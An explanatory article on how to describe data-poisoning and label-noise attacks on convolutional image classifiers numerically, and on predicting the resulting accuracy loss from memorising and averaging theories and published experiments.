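# Predicting how much accuracy a convolutional neural network loses when its training data are poisoned

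## The problem, and how to describe a poisoning attack in numbers

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. Convolutional neural networks are models for images. Such a network learns to assign labels, such as "cat" or "7", from thousands or millions of pictures that are already labeled. Anyone who can insert altered pictures or wrong labels into that collection can make the network less accurate. Predicting how much accuracy it will lose, without training a new network for every possible attack, requires a mathematical model that turns a description of the attack into a predicted accuracy. Several such models exist, but each fits one kind of poison and takes its inputs in particular units, while the phrase "10% poisoned" has several meanings in the experimental literature.

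### How a convolutional network classifies an image

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a grey picture and three values per pixel for a colour one. The first layer of the network holds a set of filters, which are small grids of adjustable numbers called weights, often 3 × 3. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. It then shifts the filter by a step and repeats this until it has covered the picture. The sums form a new grid called the feature map. For example, a filter might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. The sums are near zero where brightness is uniform and large where the picture changes from dark to bright from left to right, so the feature map marks vertical edges. Because the network uses the same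 nine weights at every position, the filter can detect such an edge anywhere in the picture, and the layer needs far fewer weights than one that connects every pixel to every output.

After each such layer the network usually sets negative sums to zero, and after some layers it also shrinks the maps by pooling, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. Later layers apply their filters to the feature maps of earlier ones and so respond to larger and more complicated patterns. In *Lecture 5* of Stanford's computer vision course, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) explain that convolution and pooling extract features, and that fully connected layers at the end, where every output depends on every input, turn the features into one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. The notes of the same course, Stanford CS231n's *Convolutional Neural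 Networks for Visual Recognition*, describe the whole network as a single differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores, so calculus can be used to compute how a small change in any weight affects the scores.

Training starts with random weights. The network converts its scores for an image into probabilities that sum to 1, and the usual loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability it gives to the image's label y. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.69 when it is one half, and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. Gradient descent computes how fast the average loss rises as each weight grows (these rates together are the gradient), then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step normally uses a small batch of images, often 128, and training runs through the whole set many times.

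Nothing in the procedure checks whether a label is right. A cat with the label "dog" pulls the weights towards the answer "dog". If poison makes up a share λ of the training set, the average gradient is

(1 − λ) × (average gradient of the clean examples) + λ × (average gradient of the poison).

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, build their theory on this mixture. The mixture also explains why the amount of poison is never enough to describe an attack. Random wrong labels pull the model in many directions and largely cancel out, whereas an attacker who computes the poison can make all of it pull the same way.

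A network with enough weights can reproduce its training labels whatever they are. In *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019) describe earlier experiments in which networks fitted entirely random labels and then did badly on new images. A high training score is therefore weak evidence that a network will do well on new images, and if the training set is poisoned, it may mean that the network has learned the errors. Researchers instead measure accuracy as the share of images the network classifies correctly in a test set that was not used for training. The test labels must be correct, because if they contained the same errors, a network would score higher by repeating them.

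Clean accuracy is the share of images in an uncorrupted test set that the network classifies correctly. Accuracy loss is clean accuracy after training on clean data minus clean accuracy after training on poisoned data, in percentage points. A fall from 95% to 88% is a loss of 7 points.

Most of the evidence comes from three public datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits in ten classes, at 28 × 28 pixels in greyscale. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of animals and vehicles in ten classes, at 32 × 32 pixels in colour; CIFAR-100 divides the same number of images among 100 classes. ImageNet, in its usual competition version, has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of the experiments train residual networks (ResNets), which are convolutional networks in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, making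 very deep networks trainable. The number in a name such as ResNet-18 is the number of layers.

### What counts as poisoning, and what the attacker wants

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a data poisoning attack as one in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. The definition excludes attacks that change the network's weights directly and attacks that alter the images given to a trained network.

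Only one kind of poisoning attack aims for low accuracy. An indiscriminate attack, which NIST calls availability poisoning, tries to lower the network's accuracy on all images. A targeted attack tries to make the network misclassify one or a few chosen images. A backdoor attack trains the network to assign any image that bears a chosen mark, the trigger, to a class the attacker picks. For example, in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) stamped a 3 × 3 white square into the bottom-right corner of some training images and relabelled them all as class 0.

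Clean accuracy is the natural measure of an indiscriminate attack's success, but it is a poor measure for the other two kinds of attack. If a targeted attack succeeds against one image in a test set of 10,000, clean accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points. A prediction of "no measurable accuracy loss" can therefore be correct even when the attack has succeeded.

Indiscriminate poisoning can be random or crafted. Random poisoning needs no calculation, because the attacker changes labels by chance. Careless annotators and automatic labelling produce the same kind of errors without malice. *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification* (Shin, Ha and colleagues, 2020) reports that an estimated 38% of the images in Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs from shopping websites, have wrong labels. The arithmetic is the same whether or not anyone meant harm, so research on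 "noisy labels" is also evidence about the simplest kind of poisoning.

An attacker crafts poison by solving an optimisation problem. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, write it as a game in which the attacker moves first. Let D be the clean training set, P the poison and V a separate set of clean images. The defender trains on D and P together to find the weights w* that minimise the training loss. The attacker chooses P to maximise the loss of w* on V. This is difficult because w* depends on P, so the attacker has to anticipate the outcome of a whole training run to judge any candidate poison.

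The assessor's task is then to predict clean accuracy, or equivalently the accuracy loss, from the attack's parameters and the accuracy the same network reaches when trained on clean data.

### What to write down before predicting anything

**How much poison.** Two measures are in use. The poison share λ is the number of poisoned examples divided by the size of the whole training set, poison included. The poison ratio ρ is the number of poisoned examples added per clean example. In their 2022 paper Lu and colleagues state the attacker's budget as a ratio, and their 2023 paper gives the conversion:

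λ = ρ/(1 + ρ), and in the other direction ρ = λ/(1 − λ).

The two nearly agree for small amounts of poison but diverge for larger ones. The table is for poison added to 50,000 clean images, the size of CIFAR-10's training set. Its last column applies only when the poison consists of images with labels drawn at random from all ten classes.

| Poison ratio ρ | Size of the training set | Poison share λ | Share of wrong labels, if the added labels are random |
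|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 51,500 | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 55,000 | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 10 | 550,000 | 90.9% | 81.8% |

A ratio, unlike a share, can exceed 100%, and Lu and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that some published attacks do visible damage only at ratios that high. An attacker cannot reach λ = 1 by adding examples, however many, because that value describes an attack that alters every image in the set.

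Poisoned examples can either replace clean ones or be added to them. Khan and Abusaqer gave wrong labels to 5%, 10% or 20% of a fixed set of 8,000 training images, so each poisoned example replaced a clean one. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept every clean image and added mislabelled ones. At λ = 50%, replacement leaves CIFAR-10 with 25,000 clean images, while addition leaves all 50,000. Rolnick and colleagues separated the two effects and found that losing correct examples harms a network more than gaining incorrect ones.

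An attacker can add images if the victim collects training data from a source open to outsiders, such as the public web. To replace or modify images the victim already holds, the attacker has to get into the victim's database, which Lu and colleagues (2022) considered less realistic.

The flip rate η is the fraction of training labels that are wrong. It can differ from λ, the fraction of training examples that are poisoned. In Khan and Abusaqer's label-flipping experiments, η = λ because every flipped label was incorrect. If the added images carry random labels, η is smaller than λ because some of those labels are correct. With ten classes and ten randomly labelled images per clean one, λ = 10/11, but on average a tenth of the random labels are correct, so η = (10/11) × (9/10) = 9/11, or about 82%. In Rolnick and colleagues' extreme setting for MNIST, with a hundred randomly labelled images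 per clean one, an average of 11 labels out of 101 are still correct, compared with 10.1 if all the labels were random. In the "clean-label" attacks that NIST describes, the attacker controls the images but not their labels, so η can be zero even when λ is large.

The flip rate η measures only how many labels are wrong. The transition matrix T also shows how the wrong labels are distributed among the classes. Its entry T_ij is the probability that an image of class i carries label j. Every row sums to 1, and if the classes are equally large, η is 1 minus the average of the diagonal. Chen and colleagues define two standard patterns. In the symmetric pattern, errors spread evenly over all other classes, so T_ii = 1 − η and every other entry in the row is η/(c − 1), where c is the number of classes. In the asymmetric pattern, all errors from one class go to one other class. With five classes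 and η = 0.4, a symmetric row is 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and an asymmetric row is 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0, 0. The flip rate is the same, but the correct label is six times as common as any other label in the symmetric case and only one and a half times as common as the wrong label in the asymmetric case. Real errors tend to be closer to the asymmetric pattern, because annotators confuse classes that look alike. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) imitates this by relabelling deer as horses and swapping cats with dogs.

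Using a transition matrix T means assuming that the chance of a label error depends only on the image's class, which is reasonable for random errors. An attacker who mislabels only carefully selected pictures of cats may produce the same T as random errors but a different accuracy, so a matrix does not fully describe crafted poison. The source of the images also matters. Rolnick and colleagues saw about half the damage when they diluted CIFAR-10 with randomly labelled pictures from CIFAR-100 instead of from CIFAR-10.

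The **perturbation bound** δ is the largest change an attacker who alters images can make to any pixel value. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, δ = 8 lets each value change by about 3% of the range, which a person would hardly notice. Some papers instead limit the total change over the whole image, which allows large changes to a few pixels, so a bound is only usable if we know how the change is measured. If the attack changes only labels, δ is zero, and if the attacker can insert any image, there is no bound.

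**What the attacker knows.** NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the training data, the network's architecture and its training settings, from black-box attackers, who know almost nothing and can at most submit images and see the network's answers. Gray-box attackers are in between and might, for example, know the architecture but not the weights. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, uses the same scale. For indiscriminate attacks, Lu and colleagues (2022) distinguished attackers who have only the training data, those who also have the network and the training procedure, and those who have all of these and the test images.

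Random label errors require no attacker knowledge, so this entry is blank for them. For crafted poison, the attacker's knowledge affects how to interpret a reported accuracy loss. A white-box result is a worst-case figure, which NIST gives as the main reason for studying white-box attackers. An attacker without access to the network has to craft the poison against a substitute, and it may not cause the same damage to the target network.

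**The number of classes, c,** determines the accuracy of random guessing, which is 1/c, or 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. A ten-class network with 95% clean accuracy therefore loses 85 points if it falls to chance. An attack that systematically swaps classes could in principle push accuracy even lower. The number of classes also affects how many random labels are wrong, since a label drawn at random from all c classes is wrong with probability (c − 1)/c. Papers on ImageNet often report "top-5" accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the five with the highest scores. This measure is more lenient than ordinary accuracy, so the two should not be listed in the same column.

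The same proportion of poisoned data can do different amounts of damage in training sets of different sizes. In Rolnick and colleagues' MNIST experiments, a small convolutional network needed about 2,000 clean images to reach 90% accuracy with ten random labels per clean one, and about 10,000 with fifty. A record that gives λ without the number of clean images is therefore incomplete. The size of the training set is also needed to convert percentages into counts, and an attacker's budget is often a count. For example, 5% of Khan and Abusaqer's 8,000 images is 400, while 5% of the full MNIST training set is 3,000.

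Readers can't identify a measure from its symbol, because authors use the same letters for different quantities. For example, ε = 0.1 would mean a poison ratio of 0.1, or λ = 9.1%, in Lu and colleagues' 2022 paper, but it means a flip rate of 10% in Chen and colleagues' notation. Rolnick and colleagues define ε as 1/(1 + α), where α is the number of noisy labels per clean one, so for them ε = 0.1 means nine noisy labels for every clean one, or λ = 90%. Shin and colleagues use τ for a flip rate, while Lu and colleagues (2023) use it for a minimum poison ratio.

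### Results that only seem to disagree

Li and colleagues tested DivideMix, a training method designed to withstand wrong labels, under two definitions of "80% noise". On CIFAR-10 it reached 93.2% accuracy in one table of the paper and 79.8% in another. For the higher figure, they gave 80% of the training images a new label drawn from all ten classes, including the true one. A tenth of those labels were correct, so η was 72%. For the lower figure, they excluded the true label from the draw, so η was 80%. Shin and colleagues list both definitions as common in earlier work.

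An eight-point difference in flip rate can explain a 13-point difference in accuracy because the true label's lead over each wrong label shrinks faster than the flip rate grows. Under the first definition, an image has its true label with probability 28% and any particular wrong label with probability 8%, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. Under the second, the probabilities are 20% and 8.9%, a ratio of 2.25 to 1. In CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a random label is correct only one time in a hundred, so the two definitions give similar flip rates of 79.2% and 80%. If the definition causes the accuracy gap, the gap should nearly vanish on this dataset, and DivideMix did score almost the same under both definitions, 60.2% and 60.0%.

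A second apparent conflict involves the difference between adding wrongly labelled images and replacing correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues trained a 101-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with ten randomly labelled images per clean one, a flip rate of 82%, and it still classified about 85% of test images correctly. Li and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet by the ordinary method on CIFAR-10 with a flip rate of 72%. Despite the lower flip rate, it reached only 62.9% accuracy at its best point in training and was far worse by the end. The number of correct labels may help explain the gap. Rolnick and colleagues kept a correctly labelled copy of all 50,000 images, while Li and colleagues' procedure left only about 14,000 with a correct label. This need not account for the whole gap, because the networks also differed in depth, and Rolnick and colleagues picked the best of several learning rates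 at each noise level.

The usual confusion with crafted poison is between the ratio of poisoned to clean examples and the poisoned share of the whole training set. Lu and colleagues (2023) attribute part of the disparity among published attacks to their different poison ratios. A "100%" attack may mean one poisoned example per clean one, which leaves half the training set clean, or a small change to every image, which leaves none clean. These are different problems that require different mathematics.

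Once the attack is on paper in these terms, its kind determines what sort of prediction is possible.

| Kind of poison | Quantities the prediction needs | Kind of prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Random wrong labels | η, T, c, number of clean images | Clean accuracy calculated from the pattern of labels |
| A small amount of any poison | λ, and which examples are poisoned | Approximate change in the average loss on clean data |
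| Crafted examples added to clean data | ρ, the attacker's knowledge, the damaged weights the attacker is aiming for | The least poison that could produce those weights |
| Small changes to the images, with correct labels | λ, δ, number of unaltered images | Clean accuracy as a function of the share of altered images |
| Backdoor | λ, the trigger, the attacker's chosen class | Two figures: clean accuracy, and the share of images with the trigger that go to the chosen class |
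| Unknown poison, up to a stated number of examples | That number, and the training method | A guaranteed minimum for clean accuracy |

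## Predicting the loss from wrong labels

Suppose 40% of the labels in a ten-class training set are wrong, and the errors are random. One theory predicts that a network trained on this set will classify 60% of clean test images correctly, while another predicts that it will lose almost no accuracy. Experiments support both theories because they describe networks in different states. To predict the loss, an assessor has to work out which state the network will be in when training stops.

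The difference can be seen in a simpler classifier, the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new image the label of the most similar image in the training set. If that neighbour shows the same kind of object, its label is correct with probability 60%, so the method is right 60% of the time. If the eleven most similar images in the same training set vote instead, on average 6.6 of them carry the correct label and the other 4.4 votes are spread over nine wrong classes, so the correct label nearly always wins. Pooling labels therefore removes most of the errors that copying a single label would reproduce.

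A memorising network is trained until it reproduces its training labels, including the wrong ones. It behaves much like a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses a single neighbour, while an averaging network behaves like one that takes a vote among several.

### The memorising network

Chen and colleagues turned the first prediction into a formula in 2019. They claim that if the errors in a training set follow the transition matrix T, the trained network will assign class j to a new image of true class i with probability T_ij. They assume that the images are independent draws from one source and that the network has enough capacity, meaning enough adjustable weights, to fit whatever labels it is given. They call the result "generalization in distribution" because the network's answers over a whole class occur in the same proportions as the training labels, even though its answer for a particular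 new image may not match that image's label. Chen and colleagues test this claim but do not derive it from the mathematics of training.

Clean accuracy follows at once. The network classifies an image of class i correctly with probability T_ii, and the average of these diagonal entries, weighted by class size, is the share of correct labels. So

clean accuracy = 1 − η.

This formula depends only on the flip rate, so it gives the same result whether the wrong labels are spread over all the other classes or all fall in one.

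The formulas that Chen and colleagues prove are for a different measurement: accuracy on new images whose labels contain the same errors as the training set. This is what people measure if they set aside part of a poisoned dataset and test on that. The proof takes an image of true class i. The network answers j with probability T_ij, by the claim, and the image's own label is j with probability T_ij, by the definition of T. The errors in the test labels arose independently of those in the training labels, so the two probabilities multiply, and answer and label are both j with probability T_ij². Adding up over all classes j gives

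probability that answer and label agree = Σ_j T_ij².

If the flips are uniform, this sum contains (1 − η)² for the true class and c − 1 terms of [η/(c − 1)]² for the others, so the accuracy is (1 − η)² + η²/(c − 1). If all the errors go to one fixed class, it is (1 − η)² + η². With η = 0.4 and c = 10, a memorising network therefore has

- 60% accuracy on clean test labels, for either pattern
- 37.8% on test labels with the same uniform errors
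- 52% on test labels with the same errors towards one fixed class.

The second and third figures are lower because they include both the network's mistakes and those in the test labels. Accuracy measured on wrong test labels can also be higher than clean accuracy. For flips to one fixed class, the formula has its minimum at η = 0.5 and then rises to 100% at η = 1, where the network's predictions always match the wrong labels and clean accuracy is zero.

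The rule 1 − η applies to a network that would make no errors if trained on clean labels. The nearest-neighbour picture gives a rough correction for real networks. Let A be the accuracy after training on clean data. The neighbour belongs to the right class with probability A, and its label is then correct with probability 1 − η. Otherwise the neighbour belongs to a wrong class, and uniform flips give it the right class's label with probability η/(c − 1). The second case adds very little, so clean accuracy after poisoning is about A(1 − η) and the accuracy loss is about Aη. For a ten-class network with A = 95% and η = 20%, accuracy falls to about 76%, a loss of 19 points.

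To test their formulas, Chen and colleagues put wrong labels into CIFAR-10, split it at random into two halves, trained a 110-layer ResNet on one half and tested it on the other. They chose such a deep network to make sure it could memorise its training data. Measured accuracy followed both curves closely, with some points slightly below them, as expected of a network that makes some errors even on clean data. They also counted how often the network gave each answer for each true class, and the resulting table, called a confusion matrix, was close to T.

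Chen and colleagues' network memorised many wrong labels at high flip rates, but not all of them. At uniform flip rates of 70%, 80% and 90%, it reproduced 58%, 40% and 24% of its training labels. A network that always gave the true class would match only 1 − η of its training labels, or 30% at the first of these flip rates. A training score clearly above 1 − η is thus a sign of memorisation, even if it is far from 100%. Chen and colleagues attribute the low training scores to data augmentation, the common practice of randomly shifting and mirroring each picture every time the network sees it, which makes individual labels harder to fit. They had no explanation for why the network's answers on new images still followed T.

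Convolutional networks usually have enough capacity to memorize wrong labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiments with random labels mentioned earlier. A convolutional network with 1.6 million weights learned all 50,000 random labels on CIFAR-10 and then scored 9.78% on the test set. On ImageNet, a larger network reproduced 95.2% of more than a million random labels. The paper also proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n images with d pixel values each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, far fewer than common networks have.

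Zhang and colleagues then replaced only a fraction p of the labels with random draws. Their networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily to 90% as p approached 1. Chen and colleagues report that their quadratic formula for uniform flips fits this curve perfectly. That formula assumes equally corrupted test labels, but their formula for clean test labels also predicts 10% accuracy when all labels are random over ten classes (η = 90%), so the end of the curve cannot distinguish the two. At p = 0.5, η is 45%, and a memorising network should score 55% on clean test labels but 32.5% on equally corrupted ones. The match therefore supports the quadratic formula only if the test labels contained the same errors as the training labels.

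*TrustNet* (Ghiassi, Younesian and colleagues, 2020) extends the formula to any distribution of wrong labels and to datasets in which only some classes contain errors. For such datasets, one calculates the accuracy for affected and unaffected classes separately and takes the average. Suppose five of ten classes each have 40% of their labels changed to one fixed class. Accuracy is then (100% + 52%)/2 = 76% on test labels corrupted in the same way and (100% + 60%)/2 = 80% on clean ones.

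Ghiassi and colleagues tested flip rates from 0 to 100% on CIFAR-10. The largest gap between predicted and measured accuracy was 8.67 points, at a flip rate of 70% with wrong labels clustered around one target class, where the network did better than predicted. With two clusters the largest gap was 4.06 points, and with errors in only five classes it was 2.97. They also calculated a curve for the error pattern of Clothing1M, the set of shopping photographs, and it nearly matched the two-cluster curve. At low flip rates the error pattern hardly affects accuracy, even on corrupted test labels. With η = 0.1 and ten classes, the formulas give 81.1% for uniform flips and 82% for flips to one class.

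### Errors that stay in one group of images

A small average loss can hide a large loss in one class. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, relabelled CIFAR-10 with only two labels, "animal" and "object", and then changed the label of 30% of the cats to "object", which made 3% of all labels wrong. They trained a WideResNet, a residual network with more filters per layer, until it made no errors on its training labels. The trained network classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects, and its results on other animals were largely unaffected, although no training label identified which animals were cats. The rule 1 − η correctly predicts an overall loss of about 3 points, but the loss on cats is about 30 points.

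Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that this happens for any grouping of images that the network could learn to recognise if someone labelled the groups. A fully connected network cannot reliably tell CIFAR-10's cats from its dogs, and in their experiment its errors spread beyond the cats. They also tested the conjecture on more complicated patterns of wrong labels. In one test, they relabelled 20% of each class as one randomly chosen class and 30% as another, and the WideResNet's confusion matrix on the test set was close to that of the training labels. In another, they moved a varying share of one class's labels to a second class. The share of the first class's test images that the network assigned to the second rose roughly in step with the share of wrong labels. A classifier that always picked the most likely label would have made no such errors while fewer than half the labels were wrong,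 and would have misclassified every image in the class once more than half were.

Nakkiran and Bansal proved the conjecture for the single-nearest-neighbour method. If the nearest training image usually belongs to the same group as the new image, and no part of the training set is the nearest neighbour far too often, then the labels the method copies must occur in nearly the same proportions as the training labels. The proof does not work for a vote among several neighbours, and they found that voting methods also behave differently in practice.

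### The averaging network

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove the second prediction. Take an image and let p_k be the probability that it truly belongs to class k. Most photographs have one p_k close to 1, but a blurred picture might be a cat with probability 0.6 and a dog with probability 0.4. Let q_k be the probability that the image's training label is k after uniform flips. The label is k either because k is the true class and the label survived, or because another class is true and the error happened to land on k:

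q_k = (1 − η)p_k + [η/(c − 1)](1 − p_k) = η/(c − 1) + [1 − η − η/(c − 1)]p_k.

The last bracket is positive exactly when η is below (c − 1)/c. Below this limit, the class with the largest p_k also has the largest q_k, so a learner that always picks the most frequent label makes the same choices as one trained on clean labels. For ten classes the limit is 90%. Even at η = 80%, the true label of a clear image is more than twice as common as any other. At 90%, all ten labels are equally common, so they carry no information.

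The theorem applies to consistent learners, whose estimates of q_k approach the true values as the training set grows without limit. Such a learner approaches the best accuracy that any classifier could achieve. Earlier work established consistency for certain neural networks, including some with more weights than training examples, but only for suitable choices of initial weights, step size and number of training steps. A network trained to reproduce every label is not consistent, because it gives each training image's label a probability near 1, even if that label had only a one-in-ten chance of occurring. The theorem also does not specify how many training images are enough.

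The limit is lower when all the errors go to one fixed class, because the wrong labels are not split among several classes. An image of class i then has its true label with probability 1 − η and the wrong label with probability η, so the wrong label becomes more frequent once η passes one half. For any pattern of errors, the true label of a clear image remains the most frequent only if T_ii is the largest entry in its row. Ambiguous images can be misclassified at lower error rates, because unequal flip rates can change which of two plausible classes is the more frequent label. Priebe and colleagues quote a 1992 result by Lugosi for two classes with flip rates a and b, both below one half, in which the best achievable error grows by a factor of 1 + 2|a − b|/(1 − 2 max(a, b)). With rates of 40% and 10%, an error of 1% becomes 4%.

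The table gives both predictions of clean accuracy for ten classes, for images that the network would classify correctly after training on clean data.

| Errors in the training labels | Memorising network | Averaging network |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, η = 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Uniform, η = 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Uniform, η = 95% | 5% | 0% |
| To one fixed class, η = 40% | 60% | 100% |
| To one fixed class, η = 60% | 40% | 0% |

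Averaging therefore helps only below the limit. Once a wrong label is the most frequent, the averaging network always predicts it, while the memorising network still classifies a fraction 1 − η of examples correctly.

The two states are also easy to confuse if the test labels are unreliable. An averaging network gives the true class, so it matches a fraction 1 − η of the test labels when a fraction η of them are wrong. At η = 40%, a measured accuracy of 60% could come from a memorising network on clean test labels or from an averaging network on test labels with 40% errors.

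Priebe and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tested them on clean labels. Under uniform flips, accuracy fell very slowly until the flip rate neared 90%. When each class lost labels only to the next class, accuracy held until the flip rate neared 50%. Both results fit the theory, but training lasted only 3 passes through the training set for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10. The networks may have averaged the labels mainly because training ended before they could memorise them.

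### A test with very noisy data

The two predictions differ most when nearly all the labels are wrong. Rolnick and colleagues tested such cases in 2017 by adding random labels to clean data. With 100 random labels per clean one on MNIST, about 11% of the labels are correct, so a memorising network should have about 11% accuracy. Their four-layer convolutional network reached 91%. On CIFAR-10, with ten random labels per clean one, the memorising rule gives 18%, but their ResNet reached 85%.

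Averaging explains these results. In the MNIST experiment, an image of a 7 had the label "7" in about 10.9% of cases and each other label in 9.9%, and this lead of one percentage point was enough. Rolnick and colleagues also tested directly whether accuracy depends on the lead. Using MNIST with 20 noisy labels per clean one, they gave a growing share of the wrong labels to one class until it was as common as the correct class. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the two classes were almost equally common. The choice of wrong class mattered little, although favouring a randomly chosen class did slightly more harm than favouring one that looks like the correct class.

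The flip rate overstates the danger if the mislabelled pictures do not resemble the test images. Rolnick and colleagues found that mislabelled images from CIFAR-100 had a milder effect, and that randomly labelled pictures of static did no visible damage at any ratio tested. Both theories are consistent with this, because a patch of static is not the nearest neighbour of any cat photograph and its label does not count as a vote on how to classify one. It therefore makes sense, when estimating η, to give less weight to images unlike those the network will classify.

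The small MNIST network needed about 10,000 clean images instead of 2,000 when the number of random labels per clean one (ρ) rose from ten to fifty, because random labels average out only when there are enough correct ones. A rough calculation gives the same factor of five. Suppose a group of images, similar enough for the network to treat them alike, has k clean labels and ρk random ones. Each of the c classes receives about ρk/c random labels, and the true class also receives the k clean ones. By chance, the difference between two classes' counts of random labels varies by around √(2ρk/c). The true class's lead of k is safely larger than this variation only if k exceeds some fixed multiple of ρ/c, so the number of clean images has to grow in proportion to ρ. Rolnick and colleagues measured slightly faster growth. Beyond the critical number of clean images, more data hardly raised accuracy.

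### What moves a network from one state to the other

**Training time** has the clearest effect, and the same network can pass through both states in a single run. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a fully connected network on MNIST for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). They replaced a chosen share of the labels with wrong ones drawn uniformly at random, and repeated each setting ten times. With clean labels, the network reached 98.6% accuracy.

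| Flip rate η | Memorising rule, 1 − η | Best clean accuracy during training | Clean accuracy after 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 60% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 40% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 20% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

Accuracy peaked between the third and sixth epochs. The network began to reproduce wrong labels around epochs 10 to 12 and had learned half of them by epochs 18 to 23. At a flip rate of 40%, the accuracy loss was therefore 2 or 33 points, depending on when training stopped. An assessor who doesn't know how long the network was trained can give only that range.

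The final accuracies are up to 6 points higher than the memorising rule predicts, although the network had by then learned 96% to 98% of the wrong labels. It evidently learned some of them as isolated exceptions that did not affect its answers on similar images. When Baygorrea and Gomes made every label wrong, the network scored 0.5%, close to the zero that both theories predict and far below the 10% expected from random guessing.

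The share of wrong labels a network has learned is a good guide to its accuracy at any stage of training. At the fifth epoch, with η = 40%, the network still gave the true class for 95.7% of the mislabelled training images, and its best clean accuracy was 96.5%. For η = 80% the two figures were 82.8% and 86.3%. Nakkiran and Bansal had seen the same pattern in a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Its confusion matrices for training and test images stayed close to each other throughout training. Someone who can verify the labels of a sample of training images can therefore estimate the loss. If the network reproduces a share m of the wrong labels, it should lose about ηm in accuracy, or 20 percentage points at η = 40% and m = 50%.

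Convolutional networks go through the same transition, but its timing varies. In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) trained a small convolutional network and an 18-layer ResNet on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, half of them mislabelled. They measured how many different directions the gradients of individual examples pointed in. Patterns shared by many images produce similar gradients, while each wrong label produces a gradient in its own direction, so this number grows while the network memorises the wrong labels and falls once it has finished. The number peaked around epoch 52 in the ResNet and epoch 66 in the small network. On CIFAR-100, it peaked at epoch 24 in the ResNet. The same number of epochs can therefore leave different networks, or the same network trained on different datasets, at different stages of the transition.

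The transition also occurs with labels from real annotators. Bathula and Joshi used a version of CIFAR-10 in which people had mislabelled about 40% of the images. The spread of gradients began to grow on average 29 epochs before test accuracy started to fall, though the lead varied a lot between runs. They could identify when the growth began only after a run had finished, so developers can use the measurement to explain a loss afterwards, but not to decide when to stop training.

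Other signals can show when to stop training. One method is to set aside some images with the same kinds of label errors and stop when accuracy on them is highest. This works without any clean labels because, according to the formulas, accuracy on the corrupted images at η = 40% is 60% while the network averages and drops to 37.8% once it has memorised the training labels. In the experiments of Baygorrea and Gomes, stopping by this rule with 5,000 images lost at most 0.8 points of accuracy compared with the best epoch. A second rule, called Label Wave, counts how many training images change their predicted class from one epoch to the next and stops at the first minimum. It lost at most 1.1 points at flip rates from 20% to 80%. The common practice of training until the training loss stops improving lost between 12 and 65 points.

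**Regularisation**, which covers methods that limit how closely a network fits its training data, has a less dependable effect on memorisation. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, stopped one of Zhang and colleagues' convolutional networks from learning random labels on CIFAR-10 but did not stop another. On ImageNet, a network trained with both weight decay and dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) still learned 91% of the random labels. Chen and colleagues' results show that data augmentation can lower the training score without taking the network out of the memorising state.

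A penalty on memorisation itself may help more. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes one, tested on ImageNet with 10% wrong labels. The penalty reduced the network's accuracy on the wrong labels while accuracy on the intact ones stayed high, and test accuracy was highest with a strong penalty. The network was a vision transformer, so the size of the effect may differ in a convolutional network.

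Averaging can also happen after training. If several memorising networks learn from separate samples of the data, they make different mistakes, and a vote among them favours the most frequent label. Nakkiran and Bansal found that such ensembles came much closer to the best possible accuracy than the individual networks did, especially with noisy labels.

**Batch size and learning rate** affect how well errors cancel during training. Gradients from random labels cancel more completely in larger batches. Rolnick and colleagues found that a small network on MNIST withstood more noise as they increased the batch from 32 to 256 images. When they simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their average effect on the loss, accuracy did not fall as noise increased. High noise also required a lower learning rate, the size of each training step. Because they kept the best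 of several learning rates at each noise level, their results are for well-tuned networks, and a developer who does not know about the poison may get lower accuracy.

**Repeated images** with contradictory labels cannot be completely memorised, because a network gives the same answer every time it sees the same image. Rolnick and colleagues used each CIFAR-10 image once with its correct label and about ten times with a random one. The network minimises its loss on that image by giving each label a probability equal to the label's frequency among the copies.

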